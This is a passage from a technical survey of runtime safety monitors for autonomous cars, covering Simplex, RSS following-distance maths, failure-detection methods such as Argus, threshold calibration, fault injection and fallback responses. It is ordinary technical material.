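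*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares Simplex to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, and identifies the switching rule as the main difficulty. The backup can't prevent a crash if the monitor switches to it too late, but switching too early leaves the car under a cautious backup much of the time.

Later versions relax parts of the original design. In the traditional version, the safe controller stays in charge after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) adds a way to return control to a neural network and retrain it. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) uses checks during operation so that engineers don't have to verify the backup controller in advance.

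This approach appeals to carmakers mainly because the safety argument doesn't depend on how the planner works. Hobbs and colleagues write that engineers can change the main controller without verifying the safety mechanism again, but warn that the guarantees are invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model they are based on. The 1995 Simplex report assumes that the state of the controlled system is observable. This is reasonable for a factory valve with a sensor, but a car has to estimate the positions of other vehicles using the same kind of fallible perception that the monitor is supposed to guard against.

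### A formula for safe following distance

A path checker needs a precise definition of "safe". Mobileye's *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* provides one, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes a collision. It can't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by highway traffic can't stop another driver from hitting it.

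RSS turns common-sense rules into mathematics, including rules about cutting in, right of way and limited visibility. The simplest is not to hit the car in front. It assumes a worst case in which the car ahead suddenly brakes hard, while the car behind speeds up during its reaction time and then brakes more gently. The minimum safe gap is:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

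Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_r or harder, and the front car brakes no harder than b_f. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, possible acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² behind and 8 m/s² ahead:

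1. During the reaction time, the rear car travels 12.5 + 0.25 = 12.75 metres and reaches 26 m/s.
2. It then needs 26² / 8 = 84.5 metres to stop.
3. The front car stops in 25² / 16 = 39.1 metres.
4. The minimum gap is 12.75 + 84.5 − 39.1, or about 58 metres.

When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must limit its acceleration during the reaction time and then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Mobileye proves that a car which always does this will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. The proof covers each dangerous period separately. Each period begins when the gap stops being safe, and at that moment the required braking is still enough to prevent a collision.

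The checker can apply the rule to each surrounding vehicle separately and then use the strictest limit, which keeps the computation manageable in heavy traffic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies a version of RSS, with separate models for cars moving in the same direction and cars approaching each other.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one number at a time in the example:

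| Assumption | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| Original values | 58 m |
| The rear car also brakes at 8 m/s² | 16 m |
| The front car might brake at 10 m/s² | 66 m |
| The reaction time is 1 second | 78 m |
| The front car might stop instantly | 97 m |

Mobileye acknowledges this trade-off. Assuming that every car ahead might stop instantly would cover more cases but prevent normal traffic flow. The company therefore wants regulators to set the values. Any values leave some risk, because a car ahead that brakes harder than the assumed limit can cause a collision even if the car behind follows the rule.

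### When perception gives the checker a wrong distance

Even if its arithmetic is correct and both cars behave as its formula assumes, the checker can approve an unsafe path when perception gives it the wrong gap. Suppose the true gap is 45 metres but perception reports 65. The checker compares 65 with the required 58 and approves a path that keeps the current speed. If the worst case then happens, the front car stops 84 metres beyond the rear car's starting point. The rear car needs 97 metres to stop, so it hits the front car at about 10 m/s (37 km/h).

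A wrong speed has a similar effect. If the front car is travelling at 22 m/s but perception reports 25, the checker requires 58 metres instead of the correct 67.

A builder can add a margin for such errors. Requiring an extra 20 metres would have caught the 45-metre gap, but the car would then have to stay 78 metres behind every vehicle ahead at this speed, even when perception is accurate. A margin also can't help when a vehicle is missing from the object list. Mobileye treats sensing errors separately and relies on redundant sensors to make them rare, which requires the sensors' errors to be nearly independent, as discussed in the previous section.

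### Errors that change the safety of the plan

Only some perception and prediction errors matter to the planned path. In the example above, a 20-metre error is dangerous when the true gap is 45 metres. If the true gap is 100 metres and perception reports 120, the same error is harmless because both distances are well above 58 metres. Task-relevant failure detection tries to raise an alarm only when an error makes the plan less safe.

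Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, apply this to prediction. Their monitor uses the planner's cost, a number that rises as a situation gets worse, for example when another vehicle comes closer. It works in three steps:

1. A prediction network generates many possible futures for each road user, and the planner calculates the cost of each.
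2. As the car drives, the monitor calculates the cost of what actually happens.
3. It raises an alarm if the actual cost is higher than nearly all the predicted costs.

Suppose the network predicts that a car in the next lane will go straight. If that car turns into the monitored car's lane, the cost jumps and the monitor raises an alarm. If it turns the other way, the prediction is just as wrong, but the cost falls and the monitor raises no alarm.

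The method comes with a mathematical limit on false alarms. Suppose the monitor uses 100 predicted costs, and a failure means that the actual cost belongs in the top 5% of the predicted distribution. The monitor raises an alarm when the actual cost reaches the second-highest of the 100. A false alarm then requires that at most one of the 100 samples came from the top 5%, which has this probability:

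0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ = 3.7%

The corresponding limit on misses is 96.3%, which is too high to be useful. The two limits always add up to 100%, so they can guarantee few false alarms or few misses, but not both.

The monitor did much better in practice than these limits suggest. Farid and colleagues tested it on 2,568 short stretches of simulated driving, which they had labelled by hand for harmful prediction errors. These results are for each method's best threshold on the same data:

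| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-relevant monitor | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Time to collision | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Worst-case behaviour by others | 0.862 | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| How unlikely the actual movement was | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% |

The test in the last row checks whether a prediction was wrong, regardless of whether the error affected the plan. On recordings of collision-free human driving, that test flagged 58.5% of cases, while the task-relevant monitor flagged about 6%.

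Only about 90 of the labelled stretches (3.5%) contained a harmful error. At the rates in the table, the task-relevant monitor would catch about 83 of these and raise about 208 false alarms, so roughly seven alarms in ten would be wrong. Choosing a threshold without test data was also difficult. When the researchers used the formula to keep misses below 5%, the monitor missed 13.9%, partly because the labeller's idea of a harmful error didn't match "the top 5% of costs".

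The check takes less than 0.1 milliseconds because it reuses numbers the planner has already calculated. But it relies on the perception system for the positions of other road users.

*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor for errors in perception. The monitor starts when a separate fault detector, such as the diagnostic graph in the previous section, reports a problem. For example, if the radar detects a car that the camera has missed, the monitor builds an alternative scene that includes the car. It then predicts how the planned path would turn out in both scenes, using 1,000 possible futures for each.

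The comparison uses a danger limit that adapts to the situation. In the most accurate version, the limit is the cost that 99% of futures in the perceived scene stay below. The monitor then estimates this probability:

risk = P(cost in the alternative scene > limit, given cost in the perceived scene ≤ limit)

It raises an alarm when a cautious estimate of this risk exceeds 90%. Suppose the missed car is in the planned path, and only 50 of the 1,000 alternative futures stay below the limit. The risk is then about 95%, before allowing for sampling error. If the missed car is parked in a side street, nearly all the alternative futures stay below the limit and the risk is close to zero.

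The researchers designed 100 simulated scenarios with perception failures, of which 24 ended in a collision. The monitor caught 22 of these and raised five false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.86, compared with 0.43 for the best alternative. A method that assumed other road users might try to cause a collision caught about as many failures, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. The new monitor's first alarm came a mean of 4.7 seconds and a median of 3.0 seconds before the collision.

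These results probably overstate how well a complete system would work. Antonante and colleagues assumed the fault detector had already found the error, and they built each alternative scene by adding a little random noise to the true one. A real car would have to construct the scene from its sensors, and if every sensor missed a pedestrian, the alternative scene would leave them out too. The monitor also took 0.29 seconds on average, mostly to predict how other road users would move.

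### Argus: taking over from end-to-end planners

Argus adds a checker and a backup driver to end-to-end planners. In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested it with the planners UniAD, VAD and TCP in CARLA, a driving simulator. Argus needs only the planned path and its own view of the surroundings, whereas RiskMonitor, covered earlier, reads a planner's internal tokens.

Argus builds this view from the car's cameras with a separate network. It then predicts the next three seconds using simple rules of motion, and enlarges the outline of each road user to allow for errors. If the car's outline overlaps another, and the predicted collision isn't moving further into the future, Argus counts the check as hazardous. It also looks for missed stop signals and for a car that has stopped without a valid reason.

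In the chosen setting, Argus switches to the backup driver only when at least four of the last five checks show a predicted collision. The backup driver uses a standard formula to keep its distance from vehicles ahead and can plan a route around obstacles. Argus returns control to the planner after 20 checks in a row without a hazard.

The headline result is a 150% average improvement in driving score, which combines the share of a route completed with penalties for violations. This figure averages two very different tests. On 220 short routes the scores rose by 54% on average, and on 20 long routes they rose by 247%, but from almost nothing:

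| Planner | Short routes, without → with Argus | Long routes, without → with Argus |
|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.3 → 60.2 | 0.8 → 1.6 |
| UniAD | 44.6 → 68.6 | 0.5 → 2.1 |
| VAD | 43.3 → 67.0 | 0.4 → 1.6 |

The maximum score is 100. No planner, with or without Argus, completed a long route without a violation, so the short routes are more useful evidence. On those, the share of routes completed successfully rose from 14–17% without Argus to 33–40% with it.

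Argus prevented 64% of violations, averaged over collisions, missed stop signals and stalls on both sets of routes. Collisions on the short routes fell by about half, but the cars still had more than four per kilometre even with Argus taking over. These routes are full of staged hazards, so that rate is a poor guide to ordinary streets.

The monitor caught 94% of the situations that needed a takeover, and 64% of its takeovers were necessary. Wang and colleagues counted a takeover as necessary if it came within three seconds before a violation. Despite the 94% detection rate, about half of the collisions still happened, which suggests that the monitor often detected the hazard but the backup driver acted too late or chose the wrong manoeuvre.

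Monitoring took an average of 365 milliseconds per frame, nearly all of it spent building the view of the surroundings. When the simulator supplied the true positions of all objects, the time fell to 3.85 milliseconds. Argus can keep up with UniAD because it runs alongside the planner and UniAD takes longer, about 535 milliseconds per frame. But at 365 milliseconds per check, four checks in a real car would take nearly 1.5 seconds, and at 25 m/s the car would cover about 37 metres in that time.

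Wang and colleagues also tested how many hazardous checks to require before a takeover, using UniAD on ten routes. When a single hazardous check triggered a takeover, the system caught every case that needed one, but only 30% of its takeovers were necessary. The setting they chose still caught every case and raised that share to 67%. With a longer history of ten checks and a threshold of eight, the system caught only half the cases.

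The paper also offers a formal safety guarantee that depends on accurate perception and an accurate model of how the car moves. The backup driver's formula uses a braking value of 20 m/s², about twice what an ordinary car can achieve on a dry road. Argus's separate network could catch an object that the planner's perception missed, but both rely on the cameras, so glare could make both miss it.

### Safe paths that fail the mission

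A car can avoid every collision and still go to the wrong place. In June 2026, Tsai and Hariri tested this kind of failure in a simple highway simulator, as described in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. They gave the car required checkpoints, forbidden areas and limited fuel, then inserted faulty commands that made it skip a checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or waste too much fuel.

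Their monitor simulates each command a few steps ahead. It rejects the command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer finish the mission, and a fallback then slows the car and keeps it in its lane. Each method went through 108 runs:

| Monitor | Mission faults detected | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 0% | 44% |
| Mission rules, current state only | 41% | 44% |
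| Driving safety and mission, looking ahead | 59% | 73% |

The zero for Simplex is unsurprising because that version had no information about the mission. The more informative result is in the third row, where a monitor that checked only the current state detected many faults, but often too late to save the mission.

Looking four steps ahead instead of one cut fallback actions from about 17 to about five per run and raised mission completion from 52% to 72%. On runs without inserted faults, the four-step version wrongly rejected 8% of acceptable commands.

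All 30 missions that still failed had activated the fallback, and 24 of them involved a failure of basic driving safety. A better detector alone would therefore not have prevented most of these failures. A car that has already passed its exit needs a new route, so slowing down in the correct lane doesn't help.

The same distinction matters on real roads. A collision checker might approve a path onto a closed freeway if there are no obstacles on it. A later section covers Waymo's incidents on closed freeways.

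### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo uses a path checker in its driverless taxis, but almost all public information about it comes from the company. In December 2025, Waymo described a separate onboard layer that verifies the paths produced by its generative driving model. It said that readable intermediate results, such as objects and road features, make safety checks possible while the car drives.

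Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes the layer as "independent" and "AI-based", and says it checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer is meant to act as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The post also mentions reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good outcomes, and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

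The layer Waymo describes resembles Simplex, but the classic argument for Simplex relies on a checker simple enough to verify. A checker that uses machine learning may handle more situations but can make mistakes that are hard to predict. Waymo does not explain which parts of the layer are fixed rules and which are learned, or how it verifies the learned parts.

It is also unclear how independent the layer is of the model that generates paths. According to the December post, the same large model also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on these signals, an error in the model could both produce a bad path and make it look safe. Waymo may have other safeguards against this, but the posts do not describe them.

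Waymo reported in December that its cars had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. The comparison covers the whole service, including its sensors, maps, planner and choice of roads, so it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes.

Neither post reports how often the layer rejects a path, how many rejections are unnecessary, how many dangerous paths it approves, or how long a check takes. Waymo could measure the layer's contribution by running the same simulated drives with and without it and comparing collisions and unnecessary stops. The company already runs large-scale simulations in which other traffic reacts to the car, but neither post includes this comparison.

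## Setting alarm thresholds and testing the monitor

Hazardous failures are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a hazardous failure occurs in 1 of every 100,000 seconds of driving, or about once in 28 hours. Suppose also that a monitor detects 95% of these failures and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other seconds. In 100,000 seconds, it raises an average of 0.95 real alarms and 100 false ones. Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real, and a false alarm occurs about every 17 minutes.

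If r is the share of seconds with a failure, c the share of failures caught and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = r·c / (r·c + (1 − r)·f)

Half the alarms are real when false alarms are as frequent as real ones. Here that requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.00095% per second, roughly 105 times lower than before:

| False-alarm rate per second | Time between false alarms | Alarms that are real |
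|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 seconds | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 17 minutes | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 2.8 hours | 9% |
| 0.00095% | 29 hours | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 12 days | 90% |

The first row matters because researchers often compare monitors at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs.

AUROC can't show whether a monitor is usable, because it averages over all thresholds, and most of them are far too low for a car. The monitor in the example could have an AUROC of 0.97. A second monitor might score half of all failures higher than any normal second and score the other half at random. Its AUROC would be only 0.75, but with a high threshold it would catch half the failures with no false alarms.

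When failures are much rarer than normal inputs, Ferreira and colleagues recommend instead using the area under a curve that plots the share of alarms that are real against the share of failures caught. Both this area and the F1 score depend on how common failures are in the test set. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested failure detectors on a robot arm that failed in more than half of its runs. In one set of tests, calling every run a failure gave an F1 of 0.73, while the trained detectors scored 0.41 to 0.58.

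### Choosing a threshold from costs

If a monitor's score is a true probability of failure p, the best threshold follows from two costs. Staying silent costs p × M on average, where M is the cost of a miss. An alarm costs (1 − p) × F, where F is the cost of a false alarm. The alarm is the cheaper choice when:

p > 1 / (1 + λ), with λ = M / F

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, use this rule to decide which objects a camera-based detector should report. They describe λ as the number of false alarms a user accepts to avoid one miss. The threshold is 10% if λ is 9 and 0.1% if λ is 999.

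The monitor in the opening example raises about 105 false alarms for each failure it catches, so it is worth having only if a missed failure does more than about 105 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is probably true if a false alarm is a beep to an attentive driver, but it may not be if each one causes an emergency stop in fast traffic, where another car could hit the vehicle from behind.

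The rule works only if about 1 in 100 of the seconds scored at 1% contains a failure. Raw network scores rarely meet this condition, so Taylor and colleagues train a separate model on 21,831 labelled frames to convert the detector's outputs into probabilities.

A common shortcut is to pick the threshold with the highest F1 score on labelled data. F1 counts misses and false alarms equally, which is rarely right for driving, so *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) also offers a threshold that limits misses, using the conformal method described below.

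### Combining scores over time

A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for several high scores in a row. Suppose it scores ten frames a second, and 1% of normal frames score above the threshold. A monitor that raises an alarm on every such frame gives a false alarm about every 10 seconds. If it requires three high frames in a row, and the frames are independent, it gives one about every 28 hours. Waiting for the extra frames delays real alarms by at least 0.2 seconds, during which a car moving at 25 m/s travels 5 metres.

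Successive frames are not independent, though. If a frame above the threshold is followed by another 80% of the time, because the same odd shadow is still in view, the three-frame rule raises a false alarm about every 78 seconds. A builder therefore has to measure the rule's benefit on continuous recordings.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, combines weak evidence from successive scores. It keeps a running total, adds each new score minus a fixed allowance, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Suppose scores average 0 in normal driving and 1 during a failure, with a standard deviation of 1, and the allowance is 0.5. Scores of 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.6 then give totals of 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.4. According to *High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection* (2025), this method gives the shortest worst-case average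 detection delay for a given average time between false alarms, if the builder knows how scores are distributed before and after a failure begins.

At ten independent scores a second, standard approximations give these results for the example:

| CUSUM threshold | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | 1 hour | 1.8 seconds |
| 13.2 | 100 hours | 2.7 seconds |

Cutting false alarms by a factor of 100 delays the alarm by 0.9 seconds, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 23 metres. There is time for this delay when a failure develops over ten seconds, but not when a pedestrian steps off the kerb.

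*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists three forms a false-alarm target can take: a minimum average time to the first false alarm, a maximum chance of one within a fixed period, and a maximum chance of ever having one. An average of 100 hours means roughly a 1% chance of a false alarm in a one-hour trip, and about 100 false alarms a day for a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that limiting the probability of a false alarm often leads to longer detection delays than setting a minimum average time to the first one.

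### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from ranked examples and gives a limit on errors without assuming that scores follow a bell curve or any other shape. To limit misses to 10%, a builder would:

1. Collect failures that played no part in training the monitor, for example 19 of them.
2. Score each one and sort the scores from lowest to highest. Suppose the lowest are 0.12, 0.31 and 0.38.
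3. Multiply the number of failures plus one by the allowed miss rate, and round down. Here, 20 × 0.10 = 2.
4. Use the second-lowest score, 0.31, as the threshold, and raise an alarm at any score of 0.31 or more.

If the next failure is just like the 19 earlier ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all are ranked together. The monitor misses it only if it ranks lowest or second-lowest, which has a probability of 2 in 20.

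With the same 19 failures and a limit of 5%, the threshold would be the lowest score, 0.12. A limit of 1% would require at least 99 failures. With only 19, step 3 gives 0.2, which rounds down to zero, so the monitor would have to raise an alarm all the time.

Using the ranks assumes exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration examples and the new example is equally likely. Treating frames from one drive as separate examples violates this assumption, because they resemble each other more than they resemble frames from the next drive. Luo, Zhao and colleagues therefore took only one example from each recorded scene in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021).

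The 10% limit also holds only on average over many possible calibration sets. With 19 failures, about 42% of builders who followed these steps would get a true miss rate above 10%, and about 8% would get one above 20%. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) reports experiments in which many individual thresholds had miss rates above the limit, although the average miss rate met it. Using more calibration failures narrows the spread of miss rates.

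These steps don't limit false alarms. A builder can limit them by applying the same method to normal driving, but should calibrate on whole trips rather than single seconds. If each second has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a ten-minute trip has a 99.8% chance of at least one. The builder can instead take the highest score from each of, say, 199 normal trips and use the 190th lowest of these as the threshold. At most 5% of new trips should then contain a higher score. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports that a monitor for software agents that plan machine maintenance missed its false-alarm target when calibrated on separate time windows, but met it when calibrated on each machine's whole history.

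### Results for cars and robots

Luo and colleagues used conformal calibration for a driver warning. An existing network predicted how nearby road users would move, and the system warned when one would come too close. Distance was weighted to count objects along the car's direction of travel as nearer, so most of the "too close" cases were not collisions. With only 50 to 70 unsafe examples from the nuScenes driving recordings, the miss rate stayed within its limit, and false alarms were well below 1% of safe cases. They estimate that about 30 unsafe examples are enough for a 5% limit on misses.

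They also calibrated warnings for a robot gripper that was about to drop an object. With a 5% limit on misses, the false-alarm rate was 11%, and with a 10% limit it was 4%. When they replaced the monitor's score with random numbers, the miss rate still met its limit, but the system raised alarms in 90% to 95% of the safe cases. Calibration can therefore make a useless score look safe, so a reported miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

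Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, calibrated a monitor that shows a general image-and-text model the road ahead with the planned path drawn on it. They tested two such models in the CARLA simulator, with a target of catching 90% of the paths that led to a collision within 2.5 seconds:

| Method | Collision paths flagged | False alarms on safe frames |
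|---|---|---|
| Model's own yes-or-no answer | 4.6% and 39.1% | 0.3% and 1.9% |
| One conformal threshold for failures | 77.5% and 80.5% | 27.7% and 30.4% |
| Threshold adapted to similar scenes | 89.6% and 88.4% | 51.8% and 44.5% |

The second row uses essentially the steps above and falls well short of 90%. The test scenarios were new, so they probably weren't exchangeable with the calibration scenarios, although with only 30 scenarios in total, chance may also explain some of the shortfall. The third row nearly reaches the target, but its false-alarm rate is higher than any passenger would tolerate. If 1 path in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1 in 600 of the first model's alarms would be real.

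### When conditions change

A threshold calibrated on daytime driving can fail at night because the scores shift. Taylor and colleagues allowed their detector to miss at most 20% of objects. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Separate thresholds for each night-time condition brought the miss rate back to the 20% limit, but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image.

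Mixing day and night in one calibration set can hide a high miss rate at night. If 90% of failures happen by day and 10% at night, miss rates of 6% by day and 46% at night give an overall miss rate of 10%. Calibrating separately for each condition avoids this, but the car then has to recognise which condition it is in. Taylor and colleagues' camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog.

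Another approach is to prepare for changes in advance. Rajaprakash and colleagues added robot-arm runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data. With one of the robot control models, this raised the detector's F1 score from 0.75 to 0.81. Labeling every run a failure would have scored 0.77.

A threshold can also adjust itself while the system runs. In a simple version, it moves after every step:

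new threshold = old threshold + η · (e − α)

Here e is 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise, α is the target alarm rate, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With α at 1% and η at 0.1, an alarm raises the threshold by 0.099 and a step without an alarm lowers it by 0.001. In any weather, these changes cancel out when one step in 100 triggers an alarm.

*The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) proves that this balance does not show whether the monitor detects faults. If a fault permanently raises every score by 1, the monitor with the settings above raises about ten extra alarms in total, and then its alarm rate returns to 1% with the fault still present. If the fault instead grows by 0.0001 per step, as a slowly thickening film of dirt might, the alarm rate settles at 1.1%, however bad the fault eventually becomes. A fixed ceiling on the threshold would limit this problem but cause more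 false alarms when the change is harmless.

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) use a similar rule to adjust the error margin of a collision prediction, based on whether each prediction turned out to be right. The margin grows after bad predictions, which causes more false alarms, so they also retrain the predictor on the new conditions. They tested this on a small model car and a race car, and assumed that the monitor knows every obstacle's exact position.

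Retraining matters because adjusting a threshold changes how many alarms there are, but not which cases score highest. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) studied failure monitors for robot arms driven by vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. On recorded real runs, a monitor's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.54 after a switch to a new task or model version, so no threshold could have made it useful. They refitted the monitor's last layer after every run, using only whether the run had succeeded, which raised the average post-switch AUROC to 0.66, although there was no gain in the first ten runs.

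The threshold moves only after successful runs, since only those can contain a false alarm. In simulation, this kept false alarms at 8% to 9% of successful runs, against a target of 10%. When lighting and objects changed together, the rate rose to between 19% and 37%. In one set of tests, a threshold that moved after every run flagged 29% of failures, compared with 94% for the version that moved only after successes.

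This kind of learning suits robots that fail in a large share of their runs. A single car might drive for weeks without a labelled failure, so its monitor would have to learn from a whole fleet.

### Splitting the data and fixing the threshold

A fair test needs three separate sets of drives: one to train the monitor, one to set its threshold and one to measure its performance. Each drive belongs in only one set, as in the 2026 audit of internal monitors. Marques and colleagues used a stricter rule in simulation, keeping all runs of each scenario in the same set.

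The builder should fix the threshold before looking at any test results, to avoid the temptation to report whichever one happened to work best on those drives. Jadhav and colleagues recorded most of their settings and comparisons in time-stamped files, then opened each simulated test set once. After release, the manufacturer should keep a dated record of every threshold change. NHTSA has requested such a record from Tesla.

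### Injecting faults

Natural failures are too rare to test a monitor thoroughly, so engineers use fault injection, which means deliberately corrupting part of the system. For example, they might blur an image, delete a pedestrian from the object list or change a throttle command.

When a fault is injected matters as much as its type. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes a method that injects faults when the car is vulnerable. In one simulated case, the car's safety margin had shrunk from 20 metres to 2 when the injected fault changed the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashed. The same fault on an empty road might have had no effect. Tsai and Hariri placed their faulty commands near checkpoints and restricted zones for the same reason. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) compares faults timed by a hazard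 analysis with faults at random moments, using 5,640 simulated runs behind a car that cruised, braked or accelerated.

Generating faults is becoming faster. *FaultGene* (2026) uses a language model to write fault tests for driving computers, which cuts preparation from an estimated 12 hours per fault type to 10 minutes. For 20 fault types and 1,000 runs, the total time fell only from 440 hours to 203, because the runs still took 200 hours.

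A good test set includes fault types that were absent from the monitor's training data, and harmless faults that should not trigger an alarm. Engineers can use it to measure the miss rate for each fault type, but not the false-alarm rate in service, because they chose how often faults occur in the tests. They have to measure that rate in ordinary driving, and can then combine it with the miss rates using the formula at the start of this section.

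### Testing in closed loop, with the fallback attached

In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the car's actions change what happens next, unlike in a test on recorded drives. Ferreira and colleagues cite research that used simulation to find safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed.

The most informative test runs the same scenarios with and without the monitor, and with its real fallback attached. Suppose 1,000 scenarios give these results:

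| | Crash with monitor | No crash with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Crash without monitor | 15 | 35 |
| No crash without monitor | 5 | 945 |

Crashes fall from 50 to 20 with the monitor, but five of the 20 happened only because it intervened, perhaps by braking in front of a lorry. Engineers need to study those five separately and sort the other 15 into cases where the monitor missed the failure and cases where it caught the failure but the fallback couldn't prevent the crash. With Argus, late or wrong manoeuvres by the backup driver probably explain many of the remaining collisions.

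An alarm is useful only if its lead time, the time between the alarm and the failure, is long enough for the fallback, such as braking to a stop. A car at 25 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 3.1 seconds to stop. If a monitor raises an alarm before 95 of 100 failures, but 40 of those alarms come too late for the fallback, the useful detection rate is 55%. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) counts a failure as missed if there is no alert by 0.25 seconds before it. A car would need a longer minimum lead time, based on its fallback.

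The test report should therefore give the share of failures caught at several lead times and the number of false alarms per hour. An alarm that stays on for 30 frames should count once. The 0.1% rate in the opening example works out to 3.6 false alarms an hour if each lasts one second.

### Failure-free hours and the rule of three

A test drive without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If failures occur independently at a constant rate p per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−pn), which is 5% when pn is about 3. So after n hours without a failure, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

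| Failure rate to support | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 hours | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 3,000,000 |

A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need 125 days to accumulate the 3.0 million hours in the last row. If one failure occurs during that time, the required total rises to about 4.7 million hours.

As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, "95% confidence" here means that if the true rate were above the limit, there would have been at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the assessor knew beforehand.

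The same rule applies to misses, with failures in place of hours. To support a claim that its miss rate is below 5%, a monitor has to catch all of about 60 test failures. Luo and colleagues need only about 30 because their guarantee is weaker, holding only on average over calibration sets. A monitor with a true miss rate of 5% would catch 30 out of 30 about a fifth of the time. If failures occur naturally once in 28 hours of driving, collecting 60 takes about 1,700 hours. At one in 10,000 hours, it takes 600,000, so builders depend on injected faults and have to show that these resemble real ones.

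Other evidence can reduce the hours of driving needed. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Their method asks an assessor to state only a belief that the evidence supports, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain value. The calculation then uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with that belief. This can save much driving when the earlier evidence is strong, but some targets remain too strict to verify on the road.

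The rule also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. A retrained network, a new threshold or a move to another city can change the failure rate. Hours driven before the change count towards the new test only as far as the manufacturer can show how the old and new failure rates are related.

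## Responding to an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if it leads to a response that is safe at that moment. The table lists the usual responses from the mildest to the most severe:

| Response | What must still work | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Brakes | Fast traffic is close behind |
| Widen margins | Perception and the normal planner | An object is missing from the object list |
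| Switch to a reduced function | Backup perception or a backup planner | The backup relies on the sensor that failed |
| Ask a remote assistant | Cameras, a data link and a free assistant | Many cars ask at once |
| Hand over to the driver | The alert, the steering and pedals, and an attentive driver | Too few seconds remain |
| Pull over | Steering, positioning, and a view to the side and behind | There is no free space, or someone is next to or under the car |
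| Stop in lane | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in the lane | A driver behind can't stop in time |

Pulling over usually disrupts traffic less than stopping in lane, but it requires more of the car's systems to be working. The car has to find a space and cross other road users' paths, perhaps using the same perception system that triggered the alarm.

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, matched its responses to what a damaged car could still do. Its list of five "degraded states" appears in an investigation report that Cruise (2024) released after a serious crash:

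1. With a harmless malfunction, the car finishes its shift.
2. With a tolerable malfunction in a safety system, it finishes its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair.
3. With degraded performance, it pulls over at a safe place by the roadside.
4. With a partial loss of the main driving function, a backup slows the car gradually and steers it clear of places such as intersections.
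5. With a total loss of the main driving function, it brakes quickly to a stop in its lane.

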